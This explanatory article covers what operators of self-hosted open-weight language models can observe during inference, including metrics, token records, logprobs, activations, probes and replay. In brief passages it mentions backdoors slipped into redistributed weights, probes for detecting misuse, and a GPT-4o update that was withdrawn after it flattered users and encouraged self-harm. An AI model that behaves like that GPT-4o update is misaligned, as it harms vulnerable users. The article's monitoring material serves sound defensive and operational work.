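# What operators of open-weight language models can observe during inference, and where observation stops being useful

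## What a self-hosting operator can see

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a developer sets during training. Inference is running the trained model to produce text. Most people use these models through a service whose owner keeps the weights private, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that people can then study, modify, share and run the model on their own computers or cloud accounts, and that the developer cannot recall it. The operator is the person or organisation that runs such a model on hardware it controls.

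In late 2026, an operator can choose among open-weight models that perform nearly as well as the best closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). When the model first appeared in October, Willison's weblog (2026) reported that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's benchmark index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 has 1.7 trillion parameters and Tencent's Hy4 Preview has 770 billion. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion, runs on a well-equipped laptop.

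### One request, from text to text

When a user asks, "Which river runs through Vienna?", the question goes to an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and serves requests. vLLM and SGLang are two common engines. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through the August 2025 version of vLLM, and other engines process requests in much the same way.

The engine gives the request an identifier and records its arrival time. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The request then waits in a queue until the scheduler, the part of the engine that selects which requests run next, has capacity for it.

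Prefill comes next. The model processes all the prompt's tokens in one pass, or in several chunks if the prompt is long. Each token starts as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and travels through a stack of layers. In the standard design every layer reads the vector, computes a correction and adds it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is that layer's computation, which also uses information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The vector that each layer updates is called the residual stream, and its value after a layer is a hidden state. An activation is any number that arises inside the model while it processes a token, including the numbers in hidden states. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 93 layers, 69 with one kind of attention and 24 with another, according to Raschka (2026) in *A Few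 Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*. Some recent designs have more than one residual stream, such as GLM-5.3-Flash, which has four in parallel. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to only a few of many parallel sub-networks, so it uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

After the last layer, the engine takes the hidden state of the final prompt token and converts it into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. Token $i$, with logit $z_i$, then has the probability

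$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. If the vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 would give them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the first to 87%. The engine draws one token from this distribution, often after discarding the unlikeliest candidates. The logprob of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, about −0.41 for the 67% token.

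Once the engine has drawn the first token, say "The", decode begins. The model processes that token and produces new logits, from which the engine draws "Danube". This loop continues until the model emits an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. A key-value cache stores the attention layers' intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Decode is still slow because the hardware has to load the weights from memory again for each new token. Batching puts many users' requests through the same pass so that they share each load.

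Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and this text comes out of the same loop, one token at a time. The blog essay *what is reasoning* shows this with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Special marker tokens separate the reasoning from the answer, and a parser routes the two into different streams.

### Three observers of the same exchange

A customer who sends the Vienna question to a closed service sees the answer but little of the reasoning behind it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developer documentation that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, the customer receives either a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, or an empty field: "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer cannot read but has to send back in longer conversations. OpenAI's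 *Reasoning models*, written for the GPT-5.5 generation, describes a similar arrangement, with an optional summary and a count of the hidden tokens. In its sample response, the customer pays for 1,186 output tokens but can read only 162, because the other 1,024 are reasoning.

Token probabilities are also scarce. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error that the GPT-5 series returns when probabilities are requested: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Microsoft listed the same restriction for OpenAI's earlier o-series models on its cloud. Activations stay on the provider's machines.

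The developer of an open-weight model knows how it trained the model but sees none of the traffic. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with the owner of a closed model, who can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 after it turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can ship filters for harmful inputs and outputs along with the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can switch the filters off. Any monitoring of a particular deployment therefore has to be done by the operator.

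The operator sees the whole exchange. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to show users the model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI withholds on its hosted models. An operator can also request the logprob of every token and copy activations out of the running engine, a method called capture. In replay, the operator stores the tokens and later runs them through the same weights to recompute the internal values.

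The operator usually cannot see where the weights came from. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed several times, and that any party along the way can introduce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. An operator could log every number inside such a model for months without knowing which ones mattered.

### Five levels of observation

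The signals open to an operator fall into five levels, from the outside of the model inwards.

| Level | What it holds | A question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Server measurements | Queue lengths, response times, errors, free cache space | Is the service keeping up? |
| Token record | The exact token numbers in and out, reasoning text included, with the settings needed to run them again | What did the user ask, and what came back? |
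| Token probabilities | The logprob of each chosen token and of its nearest rivals | Was this word a near-certainty or a toss-up? |
| Activations | Hidden states, attention values and other internal numbers | What did layer 40 hold at this token? |
| Readings of activations | Scores, features and verbal descriptions that other programs compute from activations | Does this request look like misuse? |

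Telemetry is the general name for measurements that software records automatically while it serves requests, and server measurements are its classic form. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the input and output from the token record and judges them. The main tools at the bottom of the table are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations and returns a score for some property. A sparse autoencoder is a trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features from a large dictionary.

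Operators have been able to monitor the serving system for years. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes metrics, logs and traces of that system as widely deployed, but tools for reading a model's internals during serving as sparse, and presents a capture system meant to fill the gap. One obstacle is the volume of data. A token's ID number fits in four bytes, but saving one hidden state per layer for that token takes 720,000 bytes in a model with 60 layers and hidden states of 6,000 two-byte numbers.

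The volume of data is misleading, though, because the weights and the token record together determine the activations, apart from small numerical differences, and the activations determine every reading of them. A deeper level of observation can still add usable information, meaning information that an observer with limited computing power can extract.

*AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026), a survey of five recent research projects, also describes five layers but draws the boundaries differently. Numbered from the inside out, they are model internals, confidence and calibration, behavioural monitoring, operational intelligence, and infrastructure tracing. The last two both belong to server measurements in the table above, since operational intelligence turns metrics and logs into advice for engineers and infrastructure tracing times individual operations on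 the graphics processors. Behavioural monitoring uses the token record. Model internals combines activations and readings, which are better kept apart because an operator can store many activations and still have no reliable reading of them.

Sisodia's confidence layer covers confidence that the model states in its output, such as "I am 30% sure", rather than token probabilities. These statements are text, so they are already in the token record. Making them trustworthy may also take special training. In Sisodia's main example, Damani and colleagues at MIT added a penalty for misplaced confidence to the training reward, which cut the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03. An operator who downloads finished weights gets that benefit only if the developer trained for it. Logprobs need no retraining, but the survey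 has no separate layer for them.

Sisodia also wants tools that connect the layers, so that an operator could tell whether low confidence comes from a hard question or from memory pressure that evicts cache entries. Memory pressure is a weak example. According to Gordic, when vLLM runs short of cache space, it may evict a request and recompute the lost entries later. This delays the answer but should leave its content almost unchanged.

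### When a signal is useful

Sisodia also lists the lack of a framework for dividing a monitoring budget among the layers. Such a budget should include a signal only if it changes decisions more reliably than the cheaper signal above it, by enough to justify its cost. These decisions are whether to serve an answer, stop it, investigate, or repair something.

In symbols, let $V(C)$ be the expected value of the operator's best decisions given the cheaper signals $C$ that it already has, and $V(C, s)$ their value once it adds a signal $s$. If $k$ is the full cost of capturing $s$, storing it and following it up, then $s$ is useful when

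$$V(C, s) - V(C) > k$$

The left side is zero if the operator would do the same thing for every value of $s$. It is also zero if $s$ is accurate but only repeats a signal that is easier to collect.

Whether a probe is worth adding can depend on how much staff time its false alarms take up. In an invented example, a service handles 100,000 requests a day, 20 of which are attempts at misuse. A text monitor flags 16 of the 20, so its recall (the share of true cases it flags) is 80%. Adding a probe catches two more. But if the probe's false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests it flags) is 0.5%, it also adds about 500 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, staff would spend about 42 hours a day reviewing them to find two more cases. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the review would take about 50 minutes a day, which most operators would accept.

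Looking deeper into a model does not always take more compute. A text monitor requires running a full language model, while a probe does a little arithmetic on numbers that the main model has already produced. Yu and colleagues cite work in which probes detected high-stakes conversations with far less compute than text monitors. The extra compute for a text monitor is therefore justified only if it catches something that the probe misses.

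The test comes from ordinary engineering. *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a guide to how Google's reliability teams monitor their services, recommends checking whether an alert detects "an otherwise undetected condition" and whether anyone can act on it. Signals that feed no alert or dashboard are candidates for removal. The team responsible for Bigtable, a Google database, once received so many alerts that it often missed the problems that affected users, and it turned off its email alerts to make time for repairs. Google advises against alerting people merely because "something seems a bit weird", except in narrow security auditing. The same advice applies to an unusual pattern of activations until someone has shown what it predicts.

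A token record may be worth storing even if investigators open it only once in two years, after a serious case of misuse. Google's guide suggests that teams stop collecting data they rarely use, for instance less than once a quarter, which is too strict for this setting. The guide does not cover the analysis of security breaches.

Many signals are interesting but not useful, and the same signal can be useful in some circumstances and not in others. Sisodia describes probes that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt at Berkeley built to extract simple statements, such as that Greg works as a nurse, from a model's activations. On short stories and Spanish translations, the probes came within 10% of the score that the researchers got by prompting the model. This is an interesting result about what activations contain, but an operator who can prompt the model has little reason to use the probes. When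 the researchers planted hostile instructions in the input or used a model with a backdoor, the probes' statements were more faithful than the model's own output, so in those cases they could change an operator's decision.

Some other signals are easy to observe but almost useless, such as the total memory in use on the graphics processor, which standard monitoring tools display. Gordic explains that vLLM loads the model at start-up, then immediately allocates to the cache whatever remains of the share of memory the operator has set (80%, for example). After a successful start, memory use therefore stays much the same whether the server is idle or overloaded. The number of free cache blocks does change with load. The engine divides the cache into these blocks, which hold 16 tokens each by default. When they run out, new requests wait or the engine evicts running ones, and the operator has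 to admit fewer requests or add hardware.

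## Server measurements: metrics, logs and traces

vLLM publishes several dozen metrics while it runs, including the number of free cache blocks. A metric is a number that a program measures repeatedly, usually adding it up or averaging it over all requests. A log is a series of timestamped entries, each describing one event. A trace follows a single request through the programs that handle it. It consists of spans, each recording one operation with its start time, end time and a set of named values called attributes.

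Suppose the question about Vienna's river reaches a busy vLLM server (the numbers are invented). In the metrics, the count of finished requests rises by one and the count of generated tokens by eight, but nobody can pick this request out of the totals. A log entry gives the request's identifier, its arrival time of 14:03:07 and the status code 200 (success). The trace has an outer span of 0.9 seconds from the website the customer used and an inner span of 0.8 seconds from vLLM, whose attributes record 0.3 seconds in the queue, 0.1 in prefill and 0.4 in decode. Operators can use metrics to notice that something has changed and traces to find out why one request was slow.

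Labelling every metric with the request's identifier would give the same detail, but monitoring systems keep a separate series of numbers for each label value, so every request would add new series. *Monitor LLM Inference in Production (2026)* therefore recommends labels such as the model or the server and warns against request identifiers, user identifiers and prompts.

### What vLLM measures

vLLM's *Metrics* distinguishes counters, gauges and histograms. A counter, such as the number of tokens generated, only rises until the server restarts. A gauge, such as the number of requests running, goes up and down. A histogram counts how many measurements fall below each of several limits. Prometheus, an open-source monitoring program, fetches all of them at a fixed interval and stores them. vLLM also writes a summary to its own log every five seconds.

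In the documentation's sample output, 140 requests have received a first token: 13 of them within 20 milliseconds, 97 within 40, 123 within 60, 138 within 80 and all of them within 100. The median is roughly the 70th request, which lies between 20 and 40 milliseconds. If requests are spread evenly within that range, it took about

$$20 + \frac{70-13}{97-13}\times 20 \approx 34 \text{ ms}$$

The same method gives a 95th percentile of about 73 milliseconds, meaning that 95% of requests got their first token within that time. Both figures are estimates because the histogram does not store individual times.

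These are the main measurements, as vLLM's *Production Metrics* and the design document define them:

| Measurement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Requests running, requests waiting | Requests in the current batch, and requests in the queue |
| Key-value cache use | Share of cache blocks in use, from 0 to 1 |
| Time to first token | From the start of tokenization to the first output token |
| Queue time | From joining the scheduler's queue to starting work |
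| Prefill time | From starting work to the first output token |
| Inter-token time | Between one output token and the next |
| Decode time | From the first output token to the last |
| Finish reason | Why generation ended: end marker, length limit or cancellation |
| Preemptions | Times the engine put a running request back in the queue |
| Draft tokens accepted | Guesses by a faster method that the main model confirmed |

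Collecting these measurements adds little overhead. The engine's inner loop only records the time of each event, and a separate front-end process does the rest of the bookkeeping, ideally while the graphics processor (GPU) is busy.

vLLM counts waiting requests separately by reason. "Capacity" means that the scheduler has no room. "Deferred" means that a temporary constraint is holding the request back, such as a limit on how many adapters (small sets of extra weights) the server can use at once. More hardware helps with capacity waits but may not help with deferred ones.

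A preemption produces no error. If it happens during decode, vLLM keeps the tokens already generated, and the pause shows up as a longer inter-token time. The user sees the answer pause and then continue.

Finish reasons give operators a little information about the answers. In vLLM's sample of 140 requests, 131 reached the length limit, one ended by itself, and 8 were still running. Reaching the limit this often is normal for a speed test with a fixed output length, but on a live service it would mean that nearly every user was getting a truncated answer.

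The acceptance figures matter only if the operator uses speculative decoding. In this technique, a small model or another fast method drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass. If each draft has four tokens and the main model accepts 60% of them, a pass yields an average of 3.4 tokens: 2.4 from the draft and one from the main model. At 20% acceptance, a pass yields 1.8 tokens, so decode takes almost twice as long. A correct implementation leaves the main model's token probabilities unchanged at any acceptance rate.

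One counter tracks the number of requests whose logits contain NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation. It reflects the model's own computation more directly than the other metrics, and any increase is worth investigating immediately.

### What GPU counters add

Engine metrics can show that decode has slowed down, but not that a GPU has overheated and lowered its clock speed. Detecting that requires hardware counters, which cover temperature, power draw, clock speed and memory errors. GPU utilization, the most familiar counter, is easy to misread. On NVIDIA's chips it is the share of time in which any work was running, so it can be near 100% while most of the arithmetic units are idle.

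vLLM and SGLang can also estimate how many arithmetic operations each GPU performs and how many bytes it moves. Dividing the operations per second by the chip's rated maximum gives a better idea of how hard it is working. A chip rated at 1,000 trillion operations a second that performs 150 trillion is at 15%, which is unremarkable during decode because loading the weights takes most of the time. SGLang's *Production Metrics* points out that these numbers are estimates and not readings from the hardware, so they cannot replace the counters when a chip is failing.

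### How other engines differ

SGLang publishes metrics only if the operator starts it with the `--enable-metrics` option. Its metrics resemble vLLM's, and it also breaks down cached tokens by whether they were stored on the GPU, on the host machine or in external storage. Metrics with similar names can have different definitions. For time to first token, SGLang starts timing when its server creates the request, while vLLM starts when tokenization begins.

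SGLang also has two measures of time per token, one that weights every token equally and one that weights every request equally. Suppose one answer has 1,000 tokens at intervals of 20 milliseconds and another has 10 tokens at intervals of 100 milliseconds. The slow request barely affects the average over tokens, which is about 21 milliseconds, but it raises the average over requests to 60 milliseconds.

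llama.cpp, an engine popular for running models on personal computers, has gauges for requests in progress and requests deferred. In May 2026 the llama.cpp project removed two measures of cache use from its documented metrics and added others, including total processing times. Each response also carries its own timings. In llama.cpp's server documentation, the example reused 236 prompt tokens from the cache, processed one new one in 31 milliseconds and generated 35 tokens at about 53 a second.

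Ollama is another tool for running models locally. Its documentation, *Usage*, describes only figures included in each response, so an operator who wants a history has to save them. One figure is the time spent loading the model, which accounts for 101 of the 175 milliseconds in the sample response. It is the first figure to check when only the first question after a break is slow.

### A common vocabulary, still unfinished

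Measurements are hard to combine across engines because each engine has its own names for them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for telemetry standards, is working on shared names for generative AI. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines an inference span as the record of one call to a model. The span must include the operation, such as "chat", and the provider. It should normally also include the model's name, sampling settings such as temperature, the numbers of input and output tokens, and the finish reason. If the call failed, the span includes the type of error.

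Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, recording prompts, answers, system instructions and tool definitions is optional. Software should not record them by default, because they are often sensitive and large. OpenTelemetry suggests putting them directly on spans mainly before a product goes live. In production, it suggests storing them elsewhere, under separate access controls, with a reference on the span.

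vLLM sends spans once the operator gives it an address to send them to. In the demonstration in vLLM's *Setup OpenTelemetry POC*, the prompt appears in the client program's span, while the engine's span contains only metadata. An operator who expects tracing to preserve conversations will therefore find timings and token counts, unless the application in front of the engine records the text.

The conventions are still changing. A history of them by the database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the provider field. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository still had no official release on 21 August. vLLM uses its own fixed set of names to avoid version conflicts. Furst Morgado explains in *Observing vLLM with OpenTelemetry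 and Dash0* that vLLM writes `prompt_tokens` where the convention has `input_tokens`, so a dashboard built from the convention would show no input tokens for vLLM until someone maps one name to the other.

### Diagnosing slow first tokens

Two servers run the same model on the same hardware, and on both of them users wait an average of 3.62 seconds for the first token. The time to first token has three main parts:

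$$t_{\text{first token}} \approx t_{\text{input processing}} + t_{\text{queue}} + t_{\text{prefill}}$$

The operator looks up the averages for the last five minutes, which are again invented:

| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Input processing | 0.02 s | 0.10 s |
| Queue time | 3.50 s | 0.02 s |
| Prefill time | 0.10 s | 3.50 s |
| Requests waiting | 21 | 0 |
| Requests running | 130 | 1 |
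| Cache in use | 98% | 20% |
| Prompt length | 1,000 tokens | 35,000 tokens |
| Arrivals | 6 a second | 3 a minute |

Both servers process prompts at 10,000 tokens a second, so neither is faulty. Server A has run out of cache, so new requests wait for running ones to finish. Its figures are consistent with Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, by which the average number of requests waiting equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. Here, 6 requests a second × 3.5 seconds gives 21 requests. Server B has no queue, but its users send long documents, and the model takes 3.5 seconds to process each one.

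A second copy of the model would take half of A's traffic and probably remove the queue, but it would barely help B. For B, the operator can shorten the prompts or buy faster hardware. If many requests begin with the same document, the engine can reuse the cache entries from the first request.

Averages are safer than percentiles for this calculation. The 95th percentiles of queue time and prefill time do not add up to the 95th percentile of the total, because the request that waited longest may have had a short prompt. Percentiles work well for alerts. *Queue Latency* documents an automatic check for vLLM that triggers when the 95th-percentile queue time is at least one second and requests are still waiting. Furst Morgado treats a cache more than 90% full while requests are waiting as a reliable sign that the server needs more memory or another copy of the model.

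A few very long prompts can delay other users' short ones. In that case, traces of individual slow requests are more useful than any average. vLLM's trace spans record each request's queue, prefill and decode times.

### Wrong answers from a healthy server

If the model had answered "Rhine" instead of "Danube", the request would still have finished normally, in about the same time and with about the same number of tokens. Server measurements can therefore look normal even when a fault in the serving software degrades the answers.

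This happened to Anthropic in August and September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic, describes the faults in unusual detail. Claude is a closed model, but the faults were in routing, configuration and token selection, which anyone who serves a model has to get right.

From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, where they got worse answers. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

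On 25 August, a misconfiguration on some servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The hardest fault to find was in the step that picks out the most probable tokens. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the problem. In late August engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens. The method failed only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and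 turning on debugging tools could change the result.

If the engine loses the top token, the remaining probabilities still form a valid distribution, so they don't reveal the error. In the earlier example with three tokens at 67%, 24% and 9%, losing the first would leave the others at 73% and 27%, and the engine would draw a worse token at normal speed. A counter for NaN values would not catch this. Server telemetry could in principle have exposed the routing error, which sent short requests to servers meant for long ones, but only if someone had compared request lengths with the servers that received them.

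Anthropic's usual benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and trial releases to small groups missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began reporting it in early August, but their first reports looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September.

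Anthropic then added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. An operator can add a similar character test in an afternoon, but it would have caught only one of the three faults.

### The same weights on different hosts

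The developer's own service is a useful standard for checking other servers that run an open-weight model. Moonshot AI received many complaints that tool calls from its Kimi K2 model were unreliable on other companies' servers. A tool call is structured text from the model that a program reads as an instruction, such as to search the web. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's service.

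It checks whether the model calls a tool at the right times and whether the calls are valid. For timing it uses the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the host's calls that the official service also made) with recall $R$ (the share of the official service's calls that the host also made):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Because the model's output is partly random, even the official service does not agree perfectly with itself. For the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 its average score was 84%, so Moonshot accepted anything above 80%. Some results from 15 November 2025 show how far hosts differed:

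| Deployment | F1 score | Tool calls | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (reference) | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | Above 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| vLLM | Above 80% | 1,325 | 76% |
| SGLang | Above 80% | 1,269 | 73% |
| Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |

On vLLM, the model called tools at about the right times, but a quarter of the calls were invalid. On Groq, every call was valid, but too many came at the wrong times. An operator who checked only the timing or only the validity of the calls would have approved one of these faulty deployments.

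vLLM had done far worse before repairs. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts a first run with only 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The weights were fine. The main cause was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. vLLM also turned empty messages into lists, which then appeared as stray text in the prompt, and its parser threw away usable calls whose identifiers had a slightly unexpected format. Fixes, most of them to the template that formats the prompt, raised the number of valid calls to 1,007. Most of the remaining errors came from the model calling tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's service prevents by restricting the tokens the model can choose.

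The server looked healthy throughout. In both the broken run and the repaired one, 3,997 of the 4,000 requests completed. Comparing the outputs with those of the official service exposed the fault, and reading the exact prompt and the raw output located it.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of tests that the company released with Kimi K2.6. The tests first check that the host enforces the right sampling settings, because wrong settings had caused many of the poor benchmark scores that users reported. A five-minute test of reading text in images catches gross faults in image handling. Long mathematics problems catch cache bugs and damage from quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory), which short tests can miss. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. That is reasonable before a launch or after a major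 upgrade but too long for every small change. For small changes, an operator can send a few hundred tool-call requests instead.

Prompt formatting still requires care. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses a dedicated program instead of the usual text template because the prompt has to contain exactly the right control tokens, as vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) explains. An operator who has fine-tuned a model has no official service to compare it with, so the best available reference is the operator's own output from when the system was known to work, if someone saved it.

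## The token record and replay

vLLM's engineers needed the exact prompt and raw output to repair Kimi K2's tool calls. With these and the model's weights, an operator can also recompute the activations behind an answer months after the server discarded them.

### Why tokens and weights are enough

Each token's starting vector comes from a table that is part of the weights. The first layer's arithmetic uses only those vectors and its own weights, and each later layer uses only its own weights and the results of the layer before. Nothing else enters the calculation. If $w$ stands for the weights and $x$ for the sequence of token numbers, the activations $h$ are a function of the two:

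$$h = f(w, x)$$

Attention only looks backwards, so the hidden state at position $t$ depends on the tokens up to $t$ and on none after it.

Drawing a token is the engine's only random step. Once the engine has drawn "Danube", that token's number is part of $x$, and the next pass treats it like any token from the prompt. A replay therefore doesn't need to draw any tokens. The operator submits the question and answer together as one prompt, and a single prefill pass computes the states that the server originally computed one token at a time. The answer's last token has no original activations to recover because the engine stopped before processing it.

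vLLM has had a built-in way to do this since version 0.18.0. As Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains, the tool saves hidden states only for the tokens of the prompt. That suits replay, in which the old answer is part of the prompt.

Regenerating an answer is harder than replaying it because the engine has to sample the same tokens again, which requires the same random numbers and almost the same probabilities at every step.

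### What the record has to hold

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Token numbers, in and out | The replay may process a different sequence |
| Checksum of the weights | Someone may have replaced the file under the same name |
| Chat template | Nobody can check how the user's messages became a prompt |
| Adapters | The replay runs the base model instead of the customised one |
| Precision | The replay may use 16-bit numbers where the server used 4-bit ones |
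| Sampling settings | Nobody can tell whether a token was a plausible draw |
| Seed | The engine cannot repeat its random draws |
| Engine version | Different routines round their results differently |

A checksum is a short number computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the checksum. The seed is the starting value for the engine's random numbers. Most of these items stay the same until the operator redeploys the model, so the operator can store them once and give each request a reference to them. If a request includes images, replaying it also requires those images.

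The sampling settings and the seed don't affect a replay's activations, but they help locate faults. At a temperature of 0, for example, the engine should always pick the most probable token. If the replay gives the chosen token a probability of 3% and another token 90%, the fault is probably in the step that selects tokens. A 2025 bug at Anthropic that sometimes dropped the most probable token would leave this kind of trace.

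### Why the text is not enough

Most applications store conversations as text and assume that they can tokenize it again later. A tokenizer turns a given text into one standard sequence of tokens, but several sequences can produce the same text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives an example in which a model writes "HAVING" as H and AVING, and the tokenizer later splits it into HAV and ING. A replay from the text would therefore compute activations for a token sequence that the model never processed.

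Tool calls cause the same problem. The engine parses a call into a structured object, and the application later writes the object back as text, perhaps with different spacing. According to vLLM, some parsers also correct invalid JSON (the format models usually use for tool calls). Anyone who reads the stored version would then think the model had written a valid call.

The default chat templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 drop reasoning text that comes before the last user message, according to LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026). If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before its first answer and the user then asks a follow-up question, the prompt for the second answer omits those 2,000 tokens. An investigator can't accurately rebuild the first answer from that prompt because the reasoning is missing, and putting it back would produce the wrong activations for the second answer. The operator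 therefore has to record each call separately, exactly as the engine processed it.

vLLM has made this easy since version 0.10.2. If a request sets `return_token_ids` to true, the response includes the token numbers of the answer and of the prompt after the template has formatted it.

Recording every call in full repeats a lot of data. If an agent makes 40 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the 40 records hold 820,000 tokens in total, although the final history is only 40,000 tokens long. At four bytes per token, that is 3.3 MB instead of 160 kB. The operator can store the shared beginning once, as long as each new prompt starts with exactly the tokens of the previous call.

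### The storage sum

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, one hidden state per layer comes to

$$36 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 = 294{,}912 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 295 kB for every token. A busy service that processes 10,000 tokens a second would produce 2.9 GB of hidden states a second and 255 TB a day. The token numbers, at four bytes each, come to about 3.5 GB a day. A year of them fits on a single 2 TB drive, while the hidden states would fill more than a hundred such drives every day.

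Storing fewer layers saves space, but not enough. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that storing four layers of the same model takes 268 MB for a single 8,000-token sequence.

With replay, an operator recomputes and stores activations only when someone wants to examine them. If an investigator replays 100 conversations of 5,000 tokens each on a server that prefills 10,000 tokens a second, the computation takes 50 seconds and yields 147 GB, which the investigator can delete afterwards. This takes little computation because the investigator examines so few conversations. To read the activations of every request, an operator would have to process all 864 million of the day's tokens a second time, so reading them while the model serves the requests would make more sense.

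### When the same tokens give different numbers

The equation $h = f(w, x)$ describes exact arithmetic, but computers round results to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1.

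The order of additions depends on the kernel, the small program that carries out an operation on the GPU. Many kernels split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request can get slightly different numbers when the server is busy than when it is quiet, although the GPU would repeat an identical batch exactly.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

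This is a serious problem for regeneration but a mild one for replay. The record fixes the 103rd token, so the replay cannot branch off into a different answer, and each position differs from the original only by rounding errors. Those errors stay small in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang, then ran the same tokens through Megatron, a program for training models. For the dense Qwen3-8B, the estimated KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities was 0.00064. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and zero means they are identical.

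Operators who need exact agreement can turn on a mode that makes results independent of batch size. SGLang added one in September 2025, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). With fixed seeds, SGLang's mode also repeats random draws at temperatures above 0, according to its *Deterministic Inference*. vLLM's version is still in beta. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists the models on which its developers have tested the mode, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 but none of the Kimi models.

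Such modes can slow the server down. In Thinking Machines Lab's early test on Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. An operator who only wants to replay a few suspicious conversations has little reason to accept that slowdown for all traffic.

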